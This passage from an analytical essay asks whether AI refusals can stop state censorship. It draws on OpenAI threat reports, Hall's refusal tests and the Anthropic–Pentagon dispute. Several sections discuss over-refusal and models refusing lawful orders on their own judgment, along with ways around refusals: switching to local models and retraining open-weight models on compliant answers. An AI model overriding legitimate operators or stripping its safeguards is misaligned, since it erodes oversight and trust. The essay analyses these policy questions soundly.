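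Live in the Future recounts a similar case in computer security. In July 2026, an automated attack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, on their own machines instead. Moderators face the same difficulty because they have to show a model the threats they want it to find.

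Live in the Future argues that training models to refuse dictators makes them refuse useful work in general. Hall's scores can't support that claim, because his scenarios contain no legitimate requests that a model could wrongly refuse. Anthropic's figures are evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, which tied for the highest score in July, refused only 0.01 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects when it had no system prompt. But those requests were designed to be harmless, and many real moderation tasks are ambiguous.

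A model can also refuse only part of a request. In Anthropic's influence tests, Fable 5.1 wrote ordinary messages for a social media campaign but would not create the false account histories that would have disguised who was behind it. A model could similarly label posts about a gathering but decline to compile a dossier on each organiser. Refusing the dossiers would protect the organisers from some of the fear that censorship creates, but it would not reduce the friction, because the operator could still hide every post the model had labelled.

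### Should a company be able to overrule a government?

The other main objection is that AI companies should not make these decisions because, unlike elected governments, they don't answer to voters and courts. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Hall takes the principle seriously, because a private company that can decide which lawful orders a government may carry out with its most important software has a power that voters did not give it.

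The book removals in Iowa are a real example of this worry. If ChatGPT had refused to help apply the state's law, OpenAI would have put its own view above that of an elected legislature. People who think the law was wrong could challenge it in court or vote against the legislators who passed it.

Refusing to help is weaker than a veto, though, because a government whose supplier refuses can still use its own staff or another model, and an elected government can pass a law requiring suppliers to cooperate. Human officials sometimes refuse orders on grounds of conscience, and the state continues to function. The objection also has little force for governments that don't hold free elections, because their citizens never authorised the censorship.

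Human officials decide separately whether to obey, so a few may refuse an order while the rest carry it out. Every copy of a model has the same training. If the model mistakes a lawful task for repression, it may make that mistake on the same day in every office that uses it, and if it fails to recognize a repressive task, no other copy will object.

Having models refuse only illegal orders would hardly protect anyone from the censorship described here. China's Cybersecurity Law requires platforms to delete forbidden posts, so a model that deferred to local law would have to help. A ruler who controls the legislature can make almost any order legal. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson 2026) identifies two difficulties with this approach in its headings. A great deal depends on how someone translates the law into rules for the model, and "legal orders can produce intolerable outcomes".

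A model that refuses on moral grounds avoids this dependence on the ruler's law, but it gives more power to the company that chooses its morals. Hall notes that even then, the head of an AI company or a powerful official can always get round the model's guardrails, for example if the company changes the model. People with no special access can often get past refusals too, given enough effort.

Hall proposes improving models' ability to detect what they are being used to build, and leaving laws, regulators and contracts to decide when models should refuse. Better detection would help most with software, where the purpose is often visible in the code. To judge an instruction to flag posts about a gathering, somebody would have to look at who the customer is. A contract could require the operator to say what happens to flagged posts, let outside auditors check, and give people whose posts are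 flagged a way to appeal. A censor would have to lie to meet those terms or buy its model elsewhere, but an event safety team could accept them with little trouble.

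## What a refusal achieves when other models are available

A model that recognised every repressive task and never gave in would still protect nobody if the operator could get the work done another way. The case for relying on refusal therefore needs one more premise, that a refused operator has no adequate substitute. The earlier formula becomes

share of repressive tasks stopped = a × b × c × d

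where a, b and c still stand for recognising the task, refusing it and holding to the refusal, and d is the share of refused tasks that the operator cannot complete without that model. In the earlier example, a × b × c came to about 26 percent. If operators find a substitute for nine refused tasks in ten, d is 0.1 and the model stops less than 3 percent.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. Takaichi became Japan's first female prime minister that month. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes what followed.

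The user already had an outline in six parts. Three were hostile comments on social media, complaints about immigration policy from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents, and accusations that Takaichi leaned to the far right. Two more would stir up anger about the cost of living and American tariffs, and the last would praise conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped asking. At the end of October the same user came back and asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead. The report covered every part except the one on Inner Mongolia. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October.

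Hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts. By 28 November, no version of its YouTube video had more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Advice from ChatGPT might not have helped much, because the campaign lacked an audience. In a Russian case in the same report, an operator generated seven posts from one prompt, and different accounts published six of them. A post from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57 views.

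This campaign involved harassment and covert influence rather than a platform filtering posts, but it was part of a much larger programme that included censoring unfavourable comments. The user called the programme "cyber special operations", and the user's reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. Some of the work was offline, such as making false accusations against a suspect to an employer or landlord.

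One tactic comes close to censorship on a platform the Chinese state doesn't control. The user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about Hui's replies to trigger X's automated moderation. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction.

### Refusal, ban and logs

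ChatGPT's refusal denied the user some advice on a plan that was already mostly written. With the later account ban, an organisation with hundreds of staff lost a tool for editing reports. Neither seems to have stopped the campaign against Takaichi.

What replaced ChatGPT is less clear. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that the campaign probably used Chinese models on local machines. OpenAI's report is more cautious about this campaign. The user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images, but OpenAI could not verify this. A Pixiv account that used the hashtag had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. Other software therefore probably made some of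 the pictures, but a colleague may have finished the plan by hand.

The logs achieved more than the refusal or the ban because they revealed the programme to outsiders. They could do so only because ChatGPT had kept editing the user's status reports. If it had refused those too, the user might have left sooner, and OpenAI would have learned less. Paperwork also revealed a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material.

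A developer that wants to expose repression therefore has some reason to answer minor requests, although each answer helps the operator a little. Status reports are also imperfect evidence, since officials may exaggerate their success to impress superiors. OpenAI could check some claims against public posts, but not claims about police visits or forged documents.

### Monitoring tools in OpenAI's other reports

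Several of OpenAI's other cases involve software for monitoring what people say, which is closer to a censor's work. In OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), accounts that probably came from China promoted a tool called Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. They said it read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. This focus on organising is what King and colleagues' research would predict, though the protests were abroad and the aim was to watch them.

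The operators used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code, but they did not run the tool on it. The code usually named Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, as the model that would do the analysis. This use of ChatGPT matches the weakness in Hall's test, in which models that refused to design repressive systems would still repair their software. OpenAI could not tell whether anybody had put the tool into use.

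OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) adds two cases in which users wanted planning documents rather than working software. One wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan social media for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. The other wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling. Two other users asked who funded an X account critical of the government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT returned only public information that answered neither question.

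OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest how to collect it. The user's account belonged to a group that had also asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioning and crowd movements in Shanghai. A separate group seems to have worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. ChatGPT refused to write that group's attacks on the dissident Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, but helped with routine text processing, such as extracting usernames.

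OpenAI's later cases from 2026 concern influence campaigns. The accounts described in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel. The October cases involved a front research centre in Latin America and articles under false names.

None of these cases shows a platform running its censorship filter on OpenAI's models. This is only weak evidence that such filters are rare, because a Chinese platform would have little reason to build one on a service that bars users in China and could close its account at any time. OpenAI also sees only its own customers, and it describes the 2025 cases as a limited snapshot that suggests individual officials were trying out a chatbot, not that institutions were adopting it.

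The June report gives some reason to doubt that substitutes are as good as the original. Both groups used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, an American model, when Chinese ones were freely available. OpenAI does not know why. The groups may have wanted more natural English, or simply have liked the product. Either way, they went to some trouble to use ChatGPT, so losing it would have been at least a small setback.

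### When the operator owns the model

An operator running its own copy of an open-weight model is restricted only by the model's trained refusals. It can change those by collecting requests the model refuses, writing compliant answers and training the model on them until it gives similar answers. Waight and colleagues' experiment with state media suggests that this doesn't require many documents, although they studied political slant rather than refusals.

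Many operators would not need to go that far, because some open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V3.2, resisted almost nothing in Hall's test. Kimi K3's high score shows that a Chinese company can release a model that usually refuses, but it does not protect anyone from an operator who is free to choose DeepSeek or any other model that complies and does the job well enough.

Chinese law also works against developers that want their models to refuse censorship work. Platforms have to find and delete forbidden posts, so a model that declined to look for them would be hard to sell. ASPI's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* argues that the Chinese government defines AI safety in a way that puts the regime's security above human well-being. A model that refused to help find calls to protest would be unsafe by that definition. Restrictions on chatbots do occasionally get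 in a censor's way, as when Doubao would not label requests about organising in China. But ByteDance, which develops Doubao and runs a platform that must censor its users, could train a separate version for its moderators.

### Does a censor need the best model?

In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. That gap matters for difficult research or long programming tasks, but it probably matters little for most filtering.

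Suppose the more accurate filter in the earlier cost example ran on a closed model, and the model's developer cut the platform off. That filter caught 95 percent of forbidden posts and wrongly flagged one harmless post in 10,000. The platform switches to an open model that catches 93 percent and wrongly flags two in 10,000 (all these rates are invented). If users write 100 million posts a day and 10,000 of them are forbidden, the new filter misses 200 more forbidden posts a day and flags about 9,800 more posts in total. Checking the extra flagged posts would take between three and four more reviewer shifts a day and cost roughly $65 to $130 in wages. At error rates like these, a platform could accept a noticeably worse model without much expense.

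The models found in actual cases are modest. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and, when compressed, fits on an ordinary gaming computer. Colville gave a public Chinese chatbot the instructions found on the Baidu-hosted server and got usable categories. DeepSeek-V3.2 spotted coded restaurant reviews about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which was not OpenAI's strongest model.

A refusal would hinder the censor more where the available substitutes are poor. Chinese commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan badly, so a foreign model that processed them well would be valuable to the authorities in Xinjiang or Lhasa, at least until the state's own language projects caught up. Investigating a person across years of posts, photographs and contacts also requires a more capable model than labelling one post. Some operators also have no engineers or servers to run a model themselves. The school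 officials in Iowa were using a chatbot to meet a deadline, and if it had refused, they would have had to try another or ask a librarian.

### Repression with fewer people

Even if a determined state can get round refusals, some people want models to refuse because human subordinates sometimes do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A ruler cannot repress people without the help of many others.
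2. Some of those others refuse, work slowly or leak what they know.
3. The ruler therefore has to keep orders within what enough of them will carry out.
4. Software that never objects could take their place, and the ruler would no longer face that limit.

If models refused repressive work, they would restore part of the limit. Gunitsky's worry about dictators who automate their henchmen depends on the fourth step, and there is little sign so far that this step has happened in censorship. The programme in OpenAI's February report used AI for monitoring, profiling and translation but still had hundreds of operators. Chinese platforms were still hiring reviewers in 2025, and police officers still question and arrest the people software identifies.

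The second and third steps are also weaker for censorship than for violence. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd may stop a massacre if others in the unit follow, but a censor who resigns can be replaced by a graduate with basic computer skills. When Weibo's censors left, mostly because the work was dull, the company hired more. Nothing in the record of Chinese censorship suggests that refusals by low-level staff have kept much speech online.

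Leaks are different, because one person can expose a whole programme. If each of n employees has a chance p of leaking in a given year, and they decide independently, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each employee independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking in a given year, an office of 300 has about a 78 percent chance of at least one leak that year. If software cuts the staff to 20, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The real figures are unknown, and the remaining 20 might each know more than any of the original 300. Even so, automation may help censors more by keeping their work secret than by removing staff who would have disobeyed.

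Automation also creates new ways to leak by accident, even when nobody involved objects to the work. The police-linked ChatGPT user revealed an entire programme by pasting status reports into a foreign company's chatbot, and somebody left the instructions for a Chinese sorting system on a server without a password. A careful agency could prevent both kinds of leak, and moving to local models, whatever the motive, means that no foreign company holds logs like those that exposed the programme.

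### The Pentagon and Anthropic

When the operator is an elected government, a supplier can refuse in public and defend the refusal in court. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive said the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the department would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first case and Claude as essential to it in the second.

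Amodei argues against allowing "any lawful use" because of a gap in American law. The government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A company that allowed every lawful use would allow this too. Deferring to the law creates a similar but worse problem in China, where a model that did so would have to censor.

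Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about surveillance rather than censorship, and the refusal came from the company, not the model, but it still helps show whether a government can find a substitute after a refusal. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. The deal shows how quickly another supplier was available, though it does not by itself show that OpenAI accepted the uses Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had offered to help with a smooth transition to another supplier.

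The government did more than change suppliers. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2026) describes the ruling as one about protected speech. The Defense Department can still drop Claude and buy from another company, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

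An appeals court in Washington reached a different result on the designation under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court, by two votes to one, found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's officials had declared that they could not shut down a deployed model, but a model trained to refuse could do so without anyone at Anthropic acting. A model that refuses more firmly gives a military buyer more reason to worry about when it will refuse.

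Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because, in three major cases since 2018, it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The Pentagon still had access to other AI models after Anthropic refused its demands, but the refusal forced the government to defend those demands in public and in court. It also made voters aware of a form of surveillance that the law may permit. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, and the threat of such losses might persuade a smaller company to agree quietly. A Chinese developer that refused the police could lose its licence and would have no comparable court to turn to.

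### What other measures can stop

| Measure | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Requests whose purpose the model can recognise | Neutral instructions, retrained copies, more compliant models |
| Access rules | Heavy, continuous use by barred customers | Individuals with VPNs, open-weight models |
| Monitoring and account bans | Misuse that becomes visible over many requests | Anything on the operator's own machines |
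| Export controls on chips | Some training of new large models | Small models that already exist |
| Limits on selling surveillance tools | Sales from countries that adopt the limits | Sellers elsewhere, including China |
| Law that binds the operator | The use itself, whichever model does the work | Governments that courts cannot restrain |

OpenAI's reports make access rules look weaker than they may be, because they include the Chinese operators who found a way in and were banned, but not the people the rules kept out. An official typing a few prompts can get by with a VPN, but a platform that screens millions of posts an hour needs a contract, a steady connection and a supplier that will not cut it off. Access rules should therefore be more effective against large filtering systems than against the small users who make up most of the reports. Some barred customers clearly valued the access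 they lost, since Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

Amodei also supports export controls on chips, and these do little against text filters because screening needs so little computing power. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so

chips needed = (posts per day × tokens per post × 2 × parameters) ÷ (operations per chip per second × 86,400)

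where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Take 100 million posts a day, 110 new tokens for each post and its verdict, and a model with 8 billion parameters. If each chip manages 100 trillion useful operations a second, about a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 from 2020, the platform needs about 20 chips. If it has to process a 1,500-token instruction afresh for every post, it needs about 300. Busy hours would require more, and so would a larger model, but no export regime can keep a few hundred chips out of a large country. Controls can still slow the training of new models, and so widen the gap between open and closed ones, which matters mainly for the harder tasks.

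ASPI proposes measures aimed at the market instead. It wants democracies to refuse to buy politically filtered models, require companies to disclose hidden filters, and restrict exports of surveillance technology. It also wants them to make companies, especially vendors of sentiment analysis, check their supply chains for human rights abuses. Procurement and disclosure rules would protect people in democracies who use a Chinese chatbot, but they would not affect a filter on Weibo. Export limits could stop an American or European company from selling such a filter to another government, but they would not stop Geedge, the Chinese company that supplied Ethiopia and Myanmar.

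Unlike anything a developer can do, a law that binds the operator still works if the operator switches to another model. If Congress required a warrant before the government could buy Americans' location records, the rule would apply whether the Pentagon analysed them with Claude, ChatGPT or a model of its own. The rule would work only if courts were willing to enforce it against the government. China's constitution promises freedom of speech, but no court enforces that promise against the Party.
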